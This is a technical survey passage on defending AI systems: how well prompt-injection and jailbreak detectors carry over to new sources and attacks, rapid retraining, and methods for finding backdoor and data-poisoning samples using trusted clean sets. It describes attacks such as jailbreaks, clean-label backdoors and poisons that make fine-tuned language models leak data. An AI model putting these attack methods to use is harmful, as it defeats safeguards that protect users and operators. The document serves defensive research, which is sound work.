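Fomin compared new sources with new categories of attack by holding out whole categories from training. The probe caught 44.6% of harmful requests when training included no dataset of them, and 71.1% when it included one from another source. For jailbreaks, including another dataset raised accuracy only from 69.8% to 70.8%, and for injections hidden in other text, only from 61.6% to 62.3%. A label such as "jailbreak" covers many different techniques, so a detector trained on some jailbreaks may not recognise others.

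*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) gives a more direct example of failure on new attacks. The guard model LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plain harmful requests. On 300 jailbreak prompts of three kinds absent from its training, its block rates for the three kinds were 50%, 20% and 12%.

Adaptive attackers are a third problem. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

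### Changes of subject and format

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench partly to see which errors a detector makes when its inputs change. They trained a word-frequency classifier and two fine-tuned text classifiers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, on about 27,000 prompts. Except for samples generated from templates, the attacks and the benign prompts came from different public collections, so these detectors too could have learned to recognise a prompt's source instead of the attack. On ordinary test prompts, DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of benign samples as attacks and DistilBERT flagged 2.5%.

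The subject test covers medicine, law, finance and code, with 250 benign samples and 250 attacks for each. The benign samples come from four public collections that Shire and Kim used nowhere else, including one of European Court of Human Rights judgments. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks in the vocabulary of each subject. Shire and Kim removed benign samples and attacks that were near-duplicates of training samples.

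| Subject | DistilBERT: attacks caught | DistilBERT: benign flagged | Word-frequency classifier: attacks caught | Word-frequency classifier: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT missed more than half the attacks in code but raised few false alarms. In law, both detectors caught nearly every attack but flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts. An average over the four subjects would hide these opposite failures. The DistilBERT figures are averages over five training runs. Its false-positive rate on legal texts had a standard deviation of 19.8 points across runs, so the 25.4% average is only a rough estimate.

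For the format test, Shire and Kim took 333 harmless prompts and 333 attacks and changed each in three ways, by wrapping it in JSON, padding it with other text, or putting an official-sounding instruction in front of it. The harmless prompts came from a set of 1,472 hard benign samples, of which the three detectors had flagged between 38% and 47%. The detectors flagged between 78% and 81% of the altered harmless prompts. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of those in JSON, 79.6% of the padded ones and 91.8% of those with the added instruction. The last figure is the least certain, because an added instruction may change what a prompt means, and Shire and Kim did not have independent annotators check whether it did.

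Released detectors varied more. DeBERTa-PI flagged every reformatted harmless prompt, ProtectAI v2 flagged 45% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 22%. If the company's software wraps customer messages in JSON before passing them to the detector, the company should test the detector on wrapped messages.

Shire and Kim's hard benign samples also suggest that a prompt's source matters separately from its wording. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 59.1% of publicly collected prompts that contained an instruction-like construction, such as asking the model to play a role, and 24.7% of the rest. It flagged 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection absent from its training data, but 18.3% and 4.7% of those from two collections for which the training data included paraphrases of other prompts. Wording had the larger effect, but the source still mattered after Shire and Kim controlled for wording. Three collections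 provide only weak evidence that unfamiliarity caused the difference, and Shire and Kim leave retraining with each source held out to future work.

### Retraining quickly on a few examples

Many developers accept that detectors will fail on new attacks and try to shorten the time during which an attack works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this approach in *Rapid Response*. They chose six jailbreak strategies and assumed that the defender had seen one successful example of each. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, asking for different harmful content in the same style. The researchers used these variations and harmless user queries to retrain or adjust a defence.

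Of the five methods compared, fine-tuning a guard model worked best. It reduced the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and of modified versions it had not seen by 93.6%. Text-matching rules written by a language model worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the modified ones. Without the generated variations, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% when it had the most variations.

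The result for harmless queries is less certain. Peng and colleagues report only a small rise in refusals of these queries, but they measured it on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied the benign training samples. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may have adapted the guard to WildChat. Because fine-tuning made Prompt Guard 2 flag far more ordinary text, the company should check a retrained detector on benign text from sources not used in retraining.

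Peng and colleagues say the approach also depends on someone noticing the attack, the developer updating the system quickly, and a single success doing little harm. Suppose 30 customers a day each use a new trick to get a £20 refund, and the company takes five days to notice and retrain. It loses £3,000, which it can probably bear. If the same trick revealed other customers' addresses, five days would be far too long. Peng and colleagues also did not test attackers who know how the defender generates its variations.

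*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied retraining over a longer period. It ordered 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries by date, from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector every week on the latest prompts, with its own predictions as labels, reduced the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining with correct labels gave the same result.

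These figures probably make the problem look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine only 76 attack texts with different harmful requests, and texts that were more popular on a website were sampled more often. As a result, most weeks included attacks from earlier weeks. Nearly all the jailbreaks also came from different sources than the benign queries, so the detector may have done better by recognising the source instead of the attack. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector, and they say that self-labelling fails on completely new attacks, because a detector that misses an attack labels it benign and then trains on the error. Learning from incoming messages also exposes the detector to data poisoning.

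To find attacks that the detector misses, Piet and colleagues added a monitor that tests a prompt's effect. When the protected model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the prompt's wording from the harmful request, tries the same wording with ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. It missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector (4.1% versus 0.2%, at a 1% false-positive rate) but caught some new kinds that the detector had missed. The company could watch for a different effect, such as a refund its rules do not allow.

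Developers have since built systems that automate more of this cycle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model in live use that went through six rounds of updates, each after the system confirmed a new jailbreak technique or an unfamiliar category of harm. *DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a guard against a program that keeps generating new attacks, and reports an average detection rate of 95.0% on nine benchmarks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds to a store of known attacks as it runs, and reports that it detected 93.1% of attacks from more than ten families before the model answered. The developers measured these rates themselves. An average detection rate also doesn't show how many attacks succeed before an update, which matters under Peng and colleagues' conditions.

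### Assembling and splitting the sets

The company can prevent the simplest shortcut by collecting benign and malicious samples from each source in similar proportions. Its staff could insert attacks into copies of real customer messages, leaving the greeting, order number and signature in place so that a detector can't use the format to predict the label. Several people should write the attacks, because a detector can also learn one writer's style. Public attack collections are useful for variety, but the company should add benign text in the same format.

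Before training a detector, the company can check the sets with a deliberately crude classifier that uses only message length, punctuation or layout. If this classifier can separate attacks from benign messages, a real detector could rely on the same features. Fomin also recommends training a classifier to predict each message's source. If it succeeds, that is harmless when every source has the same share of attacks, but a serious warning when some sources have none.

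When the company divides the data, it has to keep paraphrases together, as it does duplicates. Shire and Kim assigned every paraphrase and disguised copy to the same part as its original. Piet and colleagues attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak so that a detector could not succeed by memorising requests. Sources that look separate can also share duplicates. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset, and expects the gap between the ordinary and held-out results to widen without these duplicates.

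Labels in public collections need checking too. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among the supposedly benign WildChat queries. They also rejected most of the entries labelled as jailbreaks in another collection, many of which were long role-play scenes that nobody could reuse for a different request.

The company then needs several tests, each with different samples held out:

- To estimate performance on a new source, it holds out each source in turn, including its own chat and e-mail channels.
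- To estimate performance on a new attack, it holds out every sample of one technique, from all sources. Shire and Kim's test of disguised attacks shows why this matters. Their detectors caught over 96% of them, but the training data already contained the same kinds of disguise.
- To estimate how quickly the detector goes out of date, it trains on samples up to a certain month and tests on later ones.

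In each test, the company should set the threshold without using the held-out samples, then report the detection rate and false-positive rate for each held-out group. A pooled AUC is not enough, because the best threshold in Fomin's experiments ranged from 0.01 for one dataset to 0.73 for another. Each held-out source requires another round of training, which takes minutes for a linear probe but may take too much compute for a large text classifier. In that case, the company can hold out several sources together.

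Examples used for retraining can no longer provide a fair test, so when the company confirms a new attack, it should set aside some independently collected examples for testing before it generates variations on the rest. Shire and Kim froze their test sets and published a digital fingerprint of each file, so anyone can detect later changes.

Fomin warns that held-out results also depend on the choice of datasets. If the sources resemble one another, the test will underestimate how much worse the detector does on a new one. The most informative test for the company is to train a detector only on public samples and measure it on the company's own labelled messages. The company could then compare the result with that of a detector also trained on some of its messages, to see how much further labelling would help.

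## Cleaning training data against a trusted clean set

The company has no confirmed poisoned examples to train a detector for the support conversations it bought, but it has some trusted records of its own. Researchers have used clean reference sets like this to identify which of several competing patterns in untrusted data is genuine, and to change how a model trains so that poisoned examples stand out. Both uses assume that the reference set contains no poison, which is hard to guarantee when all the data come from outside.

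### What a few trusted samples can settle

Suppose half of the purchased conversations record refunds that average £20, the other half record refunds that average £70, and the two halves are otherwise alike. One half is genuine and an attacker wrote the other. No analysis of the conversations alone can reveal which half is genuine, but the company could find out by comparing them with a handful of refunds it has checked itself.

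Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use a case like this to motivate the semi-verified model. The learner receives $n$ data points. An unknown subset of $\alpha n$ points comes from the distribution of interest, $p^*$, and the other $(1-\alpha)n$ can be anything, including points an attacker chose. The learner also receives $k$ verified points known to come from $p^*$. Charikar and colleagues ask how small $k$ can be.

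If at most half the data are genuine and none are verified, the learner can only offer a list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If a quarter are genuine, for example, an attacker can build three fake groups that look just as convincing, so the list needs at least four answers. The list can still be short, because fake data either resemble the genuine data and shift the answer only slightly, or differ a lot and form a separate group, which adds one candidate. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that the best candidate is within roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the truth, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data that are genuine and $\sigma$ bounds their spread in any direction. With a quarter of the data genuine, that is about $2\sigma$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

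The verified points then choose among the candidates. Charikar and colleagues say informally that about $\log m$ verified points should be enough for $m$ candidates. To see why, suppose each wrong candidate has at most an even chance of fitting any one verified point. Its chance of fitting all $k$ is at most $1/2^k$, so the chance that any wrong candidate survives is at most

$$\frac{m-1}{2^k}$$

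With 1,000 candidates and 17 verified points, this is 0.8%. Keeping it at 0.8% with a million candidates would take only ten more points. Candidates close to the truth take more points to rule out, because they fit most of them.

Conversely, a learner with no verified points can draw $k$ untrusted points at random and treat them as verified. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is genuine, all $k$ points are genuine with probability about $\alpha^k$, so the learner has to repeat this about $(1/\alpha)^k$ times and keep every answer. When half the data is genuine, a learner with ten verified points avoids having to keep about 1,000 candidate answers.

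*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that verified answers can help even when very few reviewers are honest. In one version of the problem, each reviewer gives yes-or-no answers about ten randomly chosen items, and honest reviewers make no mistakes. If more than 1 in 1,024 reviewers is honest, a fixed number of verified answers is enough to recover the correct answers for nearly all the other items, however many there are.

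The limit of 1,024 is the number of possible combinations of ten yes-or-no answers, $2^{10}$. For any ten items, the good reviewers alone make up more than 1/1,024 of the replies, and they all give the correct combination. The learner can therefore rule out any combination given by 1/1,024 of the reviewers or fewer, and at least one combination is always that rare. The remaining sets of answers for all the items fall into a limited number of groups of similar sets, and the verified answers identify the right group. In the simplest case, the data show only that every item has the same answer, and one verified item is enough to tell whether it is yes or no. However, the number of reviewers needed grows like the tenth power of the number of items, which is $10^{20}$ for 100 items.

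Until recently, lists of candidates for an average were also rather inaccurate when little of the data was genuine. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that a longer list can contain an answer within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Their result is for Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction. The length $L$ of the list satisfies

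$$\ln L\le C\left(\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant, and choosing among the candidates takes on the order of $\ln L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points. Neither number depends on how many dimensions the data have.

If $C$ and the other constants are 1, a quarter of the data are genuine and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the list has about 2,200 candidates, and about 31 trusted points are enough to choose among them. In 1,000 dimensions, estimating the average from trusted points alone would take about 4,000. However, the method of Chen and colleagues also requires at least $e^L$ untrusted points, here a number with more than 900 digits. Their result shows how much trusted samples could achieve in principle, but nobody could run the method with these settings.

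All these guarantees cover only accuracy on data like the verified points, so they do not cover backdoors. If the company's trusted conversations never contain the trigger, a backdoored model performs as well on them as a clean one, and collecting more of them would not help the company tell the two apart. To find a backdoor, the company has to use its clean samples differently.

### Confusion training

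Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, developed a method that they call confusion training. Most earlier detectors train a model on the poisoned data in the ordinary way and then look for signs of the attack in it, such as a separate cluster of activations. These detectors fail if the attacker has designed the poisons so that no cluster forms. Confusion training instead stops the model from learning the ordinary task while leaving it able to learn the backdoor. It has four steps:

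1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data in the ordinary way, so that it learns both the ordinary task and any backdoor.
2. Draw a batch of untrusted images with their given labels, and a batch of clean reference images. Give each reference image a random wrong label.
3. Train the classifier on both batches, with more weight on the mislabelled one, then return to step 2. Repeat this many times.
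4. Run the classifier on every untrusted image, and flag the image if the prediction matches its given label.

In step 3, the classifier minimises

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{untrusted}}+(\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{mislabelled}}}{\lambda}$$

where each $\ell$ is the error on one batch and $\lambda$ is greater than 2.

For example, suppose an attacker has put a small patch on some images and labelled them "dog". The mislabelled batches contain ordinary dogs labelled "ship", then "frog", then "truck", so looking like a dog no longer predicts any label. The classifier starts to misclassify the clean dogs in the untrusted data. But no reference image has the patch, so these batches contain no counterexamples to the link between the patch and "dog". The classifier still classifies patched images as "dog", which matches their given label, so the method flags them.

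The wrong labels have to change every time, because otherwise the classifier could memorise them and still fit everything else. Excluding the correct label pushes accuracy on clean images below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, which reduces false alarms. The defender does not need labels for the reference images, since the classifier from step 1 can supply them. Qi and colleagues run several rounds and, after each one, discard the untrusted images that the classifier fits worst, so that poisons make up a growing share of the rest. At the end, they flag images only in classes that look like targets of an attack.

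They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 11 attacks, first with 2,000 clean images and then with fewer. The table shows five of the attacks and a dataset with no poison. SIG is a clean-label attack, and WaNet gives each image its own form of the trigger. The two "Adap" attacks evade detectors that look for clusters of activations. The last column shows the attack success rate after retraining on the data cleaned using 250 clean images.

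| Attack | Detection, 2,000 clean images | False positives, 2,000 clean images | Detection, 250 clean images | False positives, 250 clean images | Attack success after cleaning with 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – | 2.2% | – | 12.5% | – |
| BadNet | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 14.4% | 1.0% |
| SIG | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 0.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 84.3% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
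| Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 92.7% | 21.4% | 2.1% |

Detection stayed fairly high with the smaller reference set, but false positives rose sharply. With Adap-Blend, the method discarded about a fifth of the clean training images. Classifiers retrained on the remaining data still had an accuracy of 91.7% to 92.7% across the 11 attacks, compared with about 94% for a classifier trained on the full clean dataset. Losing a fifth of the data might do more harm to a company whose dataset is small or includes rare cases that it needs to keep.

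SPECTRE, one of the better detectors that look for clusters, caught 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poisons and 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poisons on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of traffic-sign photographs, it caught no poisons of either kind, while confusion training caught over 94% of both. However, confusion training was stable with two of the four network types that Qi and colleagues tried and often failed with the other two, apparently because those are harder to train.

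Qi and colleagues attribute the false positives to small reference sets that represent the clean data poorly. By the same reasoning, a large reference set could cause false positives if it came from a different source. Suppose the company bought photographs of furniture and kitchenware to train its classifier of returned goods, but had reference photographs only of kitchenware. Confusion training would disrupt what the classifier had learned about kettles but might leave it able to recognise damaged chairs. If so, the method would flag clean photographs of chairs. The method is also hard to apply to the purchased conversations, because it compares one predicted label with one given label, and a support conversation has no single label.

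### When the reference set contains poison

If a few images with the trigger got into the reference set, confusion training would give them random labels too and so weaken the link that it relies on to expose the poisons. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured the effect of such contamination on five other defences that use a clean reference set. Three of these look for backdoors in different places:

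- The frequency detector examines individual images for traces of a trigger.
- MNTD examines finished models. It uses the reference set to train 256 clean models and 256 poisoned ones, and learns to tell them apart.
- Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that pushes clean images into one class. It then fine-tunes the model on reference images that carry the pattern and have their correct labels.

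I-BAU also fine-tunes the model this way but puts the pattern on fewer reference images. MW-Net deals with wrong labels by using the reference set to weight each training sample.

| Defence | Measure | No defence, or guessing | Clean reference set | Poisons added to the reference set | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisons caught (higher is better) | 50% | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
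| MNTD | AUC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.999 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Attack success (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy (higher is better) | 70.0% | 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% |

With one poisoned image among 100 reference images, the frequency detector did much worse than deleting half the data at random. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two fine-tuning defences to how many reference images with the pattern each one uses. Each such image helps the model forget the backdoor, and each poisoned image teaches the model the backdoor again. I-BAU uses fewer images with the pattern, so fewer poisoned images can cancel their effect.

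Zeng and colleagues conclude that poisoning less than 1% of the reference set is enough to make these defences much worse, but in the table only I-BAU was tested below 1%. The frequency detector and MNTD were tested at 1%, Neural Cleanse at 3%, and MW-Net at 20%, where it was still 12 points better than no defence.

The result for the frequency detector may also depend on which poison gets into the reference set. In another test, Zeng and colleagues drew the detector's reference set at random from data in which 5% of samples were poisons, so a set of 100 images would usually have contained about five. The detector still caught 44.9% of the same kind of attack, far more than with a single poison in the first test. Both detection rates are poor, but they do not support a precise rule about how much contamination a defence can tolerate.

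A defender who picks reference samples at random is likely to include some poisoned ones. If 1% of the data are poisoned, 100 samples are all clean only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). If 0.1% are poisoned, the chance is 90% for 100 samples but 37% for 1,000. A larger reference set represents the clean data better, as the results for confusion training show, but is also more likely to contain a poisoned sample.

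These results are from 2022 for small image classifiers, and a newer defence may be more or less sensitive. The company can repeat the check on any defence it is considering. It would start with reference samples it made itself, add one poisoned sample of its own, then several, and measure how well the defence works each time.

### Asking people to pick out clean samples

The obvious way to get a clean reference set is to have people inspect the samples. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each set containing 100 poisoned images from a different attack, and split the annotators into groups of three, one group per set. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

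The last column of the table gives the share of accepted images that would be poisons, calculated from the miss rates and the 9.13% of clean images that annotators wrongly rejected on average. Before inspection, 10% of the images were poisons.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Annotators | Poisons missed | Poison among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
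| Image and label | 10 | 30 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | 15 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

Annotators did well when the label was wrong, because a frog labelled "truck" is easy to notice. They did hardly better than chance on clean-label poisons, where the attacker had changed only the image, because their main clue, a mismatch between image and label, was missing. For comparison, someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisons.

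Even the better results leave too many poisoned images for some defences to work well. If 1.3% of a reference set of 1,000 images were poisoned, it would contain about 13 poisoned images. Ten were enough to bring MNTD close to random guessing, and eight largely disabled I-BAU. Zeng and colleagues contrast these findings with the traditional view that human supervision is the last line of defence against poisoning.

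The study's figure for label-only poisons comes from only three people and one attack. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues say that higher resolution might change the results. Annotators might notice an alteration in a large photograph that they would miss in a tiny one, but an attacker would also have more pixels in which to spread it. In text, someone reading the purchased conversations might notice an odd product code, but would have no reason to suspect an ordinary phrase that an attacker had chosen as the trigger. Inspectors must also be paid for the time they spend on each sample.

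### Letting an algorithm choose

A defender could instead run an outlier detector on the untrusted data and keep the samples that look most normal. Zeng and colleagues used five such methods to select 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class. None reliably produced a clean set, and several did worse than random selection. In one test, 10% of the dog images carried a clean-label backdoor called Narcissus. A method that kept the images closest to a reconstructed "typical" dog selected 100 images, all of them poisoned.

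Their own method, Meta-Sift, splits the data in two and looks for the split in which a model trained on one part does worst on the other. The reasoning is that a model trained only on clean data will make large errors on poisons, because their labels or contents do not follow the clean pattern. If $B$ is the part used for training, $D$ is the whole dataset, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ is the error on one sample, Meta-Sift looks for

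$$B^*=\arg\max_B\sum_{z\in D\setminus B}L(\theta_B,z),\qquad \theta_B=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)$$

The second expression trains a model on $B$, and the first chooses $B$ to make this model's total error on the remaining samples as large as possible. $B$ must contain the same number of samples from each class and at least half of all the data. Without that condition, the method could instead train on the poisons and reject the clean samples. It therefore assumes that poisons are a minority.

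Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead of putting it wholly in one part. A small second network sets the weight from the sample's error. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train the main model once through all the data, with every weight at 1.
2. Go through the data again in batches. For each batch, make a trial update of the main model, then adjust the small network so that samples with low weights have high errors.
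3. Update the main model with the new weights.
4. Repeat the whole procedure several times from different random starting points.
5. Crop, rotate, flip and blur every sample at random, have each pair of networks weigh the result, and average the weights.
6. Keep the samples with the highest average weights in each class.

Zeng and colleagues expect clean samples to keep high weights under such changes more consistently than poisoned samples do. On CIFAR-10, the procedure took about 500 seconds, while most of the older methods took more than 5,000 because they first had to train a full model.

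In each of 12 attack settings, Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 without including any poisoned ones. It also made no errors on three ten-class samples of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The defences worked about as well with these reference sets as with clean ones. After the I-BAU defence, one attack's success rate on traffic signs was 10.7% with a set chosen by Meta-Sift, 12.6% with a clean set, and 96.6% with a set drawn at random from the poisoned data.

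The claim of 100% purity applies only to small selections. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 images, or 10% of the data, before its selection began to include label-flipped samples. Against the Narcissus attack, purity stayed high only up to about 2,000 images. Meta-Sift and people are both least effective against attacks that change only the image, but Meta-Sift does far better than people.

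Zeng and colleagues also tried two attacks that used full knowledge of Meta-Sift. The poisons received higher weights, but none reached the top 1,000. The researchers leave open whether a better attack exists. These tests, like the human study, date from 2022.

Selecting the samples that fit best may also leave out unusual but legitimate ones. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift favours consistent samples, and that this is why it sometimes works better than a random clean set. This consistency may help a defence that searches for a trigger, but it could hurt confusion training, which needs reference samples that represent all the clean data. If a similar method selected the company's conversations, the reference set might contain many routine delivery questions and hardly any complaints about a damaged piano.

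### Filtering text for fine-tuning

The experiments above mostly use images, but the company's immediate problem is text. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether existing filters could find poisons among examples for fine-tuning a language model. The poisons were meant to make the model reveal other contributors' training data. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 of them with 5,040 benign instruction-response pairs about mathematics.

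They tested three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK), which look for texts unlike the rest. Each detector examined the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together, with duplicate texts removed. It then flagged the most unusual 2%, roughly the true share of poisons in the mixture. A company would not know this share. The table shows the percentage of poisons caught.

| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Both together |
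|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Five of the nine combinations caught no poisons. Flagging 2% of the texts at random would catch about 2% of the poisons, so SIK did no better than chance on responses. DATE's 40% on instructions was only about two poisons, since it flagged about 100 texts at most and only 2% of those were poisons. So only about five different poisoned instructions can have remained after deduplication.

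CVDD did best on responses, where 36.9% of the texts it flagged were poisons, but it still missed most of the poisons. A language model that judged each pair for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities caught 4.1% of the poisons. Of the pairs it flagged, 1.7% were poisons, slightly less than the poisons' share of the mixture, so it was also no better than picking at random.

Furukawa and Oprea explain that the poisons resembled ordinary examples on the same subject and contained nothing harmful or garbled. An anomaly detector flags unusual text and a quality judge flags bad text, but these poisons were neither unusual nor bad. The result covers only one attack and one dataset of mathematics problems, so other poisons may be easier to find.

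Comparing the purchased conversations with the company's own records could help if the poisoned conversations differed from those records more than the vendor's clean ones do, but that seems unlikely for poisons like these. The vendor's conversations also come from other shops with different products, policies and writing styles, so the comparison would probably flag many harmless ones, just as detectors of malicious prompts flag harmless text from unfamiliar sources.

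The company can measure both problems before it relies on a filter. It can estimate the false-positive rate by running the filter on conversations from another business that it has good reason to trust. It can estimate the detection rate by planting its own poisons in a copy of the purchased data and counting how many the filter removes. Some of these should read like ordinary support conversations, because a test with only strange or hostile text would overstate the detection rate.

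## Finding and undoing poison from a few confirmed examples

A defence built only on clean examples has to treat anything unusual as suspect, including a genuine complaint about a damaged piano. Suppose an employee confirms that an attacker planted two of the purchased conversations. Those two show which region of the data the attack uses, so the company can look for conversations that resemble them more than they resemble genuine ones.

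If the planted conversations share a visible feature, such as an odd product code, a text search may find the rest. The methods in this section are for poisons whose common feature is hidden. Researchers have tested these methods on image classifiers, so the results are only a rough guide to how well they would work on conversations.

### Comparing samples with confirmed poisons

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has a very small verified set. For CIFAR-10, it contains 20 clean images, two from each class, and two confirmed poisons. A classifier trained on these 22 images would memorise them. Training a small classifier on another network's activations doesn't help much, because clean-label poisons differ from clean images only in fine detail, and activations that preserve this detail contain too many numbers for 22 examples to determine a weight for each.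 SAGE therefore uses the verified set only for comparison and fits no weights to it.

To compare images, SAGE needs a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Han and colleagues trained theirs on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs in 100 classes:

1. Draw four groups of 200 images, with two images from every class in each group.
2. Use one group as the reference. Predict the label of every image in the other groups by averaging the reference labels, with more weight on the labels of similar images.
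3. Adjust the extractor to make these predictions more accurate.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups as the reference, then draw new groups.

An image gets the right label only if the reference images from its class have similar lists, so the extractor learns to place such images close together. After this training, which took about 30 minutes, the extractor stays fixed. SAGE then applies the same averaging rule to the untrusted data, with the verified set $G$ as the reference and "poisoned" or "clean" in place of the class labels. The score of image $i$ is

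$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 if verified image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the two images' lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The scale $\tau$, which the extractor learns during training, controls how much of the weight goes to the most similar images. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5, meaning the confirmed poisons have at least half the total weight.

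Suppose the scale is 10 and an untrusted image has a similarity of 0.8 to one confirmed poison and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three clean images. The poison's weight is $e^8$, or about 2,981, and the clean images' weights add up to about 223. The score is 2,981/3,204, or 0.93, so SAGE removes the image. If the verified set instead had twenty clean images, each with a similarity of 0.6, their weights would add up to about 8,069. The score would be 0.27, and SAGE would keep the image even though the poison is still the most similar example.

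With two poisons and 20 clean images, an untrusted image therefore has to be much more similar to the poisons than to the clean images. If it is equally similar to both poisons and equally similar to all the clean images, its similarity to the poisons has to exceed its similarity to the clean images by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. Han and colleagues report a learned scale $\tau$ of about 13 in one experiment and 3.5 in another, apparently with the same settings. The required differences would be 0.18 and 0.65 respectively, so $\tau$ is worth checking when reproducing SAGE.

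### What SAGE finds and removes

Han and colleagues first tested three clean-label attacks, each designed to make the trained model misclassify one chosen image. Each attack was run at three strengths, with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the poisoned images on average, and removed between 769 and 995 images, or 1.5% to 2.0% of the training data. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. Scanning the whole training set took four minutes.

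The table compares defences against two of the attacks at medium strength. Deep k-NN flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among similar training images. EPIC drops images that affect training differently from the others.

| Defence | Bullseye polytope: poisons found | Bullseye polytope: images removed | Bullseye polytope: attack success | Gradient matching: poisons found | Gradient matching: images removed | Gradient matching: attack success |
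|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | – | – | 95% |
| SAGE | 496 | 832 | 0% | 480 | 897 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 176 | 363 | 0% | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| EPIC | 481 | 9,237 | 15% | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |
| Meta-Sift | 84 | 1,000 | 35% | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Confusion training | not given | not given | 70% | not given | not given | 15% |

EPIC matched SAGE's success rate against gradient matching but discarded 40% of the training data. The comparison puts Meta-Sift at a disadvantage because Zeng and colleagues designed it to select a small clean subset. Han and colleagues instead used it to discard the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, so the result is only weak evidence of how clean its highest-ranked images are.

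The success rates are rough because each comes from 20 poisoned datasets, so 5% is a single success, and zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The gradient-matching results are also hard to interpret, because Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, yet the success rate fell from 95% to 10%. The attack may depend mostly on a few of the poisons, or the retraining itself may have weakened it. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell under every defence, from 95% to between 88% and 91%, including under Deep k-NN, which had removed less than 0.5% of the data. For this attack, the number of poisons found is therefore better evidence for SAGE than the success rate.

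SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images. The three "Wicked" attacks select the images that have the most effect when poisoned. Activation clustering and FLARE, like SPECTRE, look for clusters in a model's activations.

| Defence | Narcissus: attack success | Wicked-BadNets: attack success | Wicked-Blended: attack success | Wicked-SIG: attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
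|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.5–95.2% |
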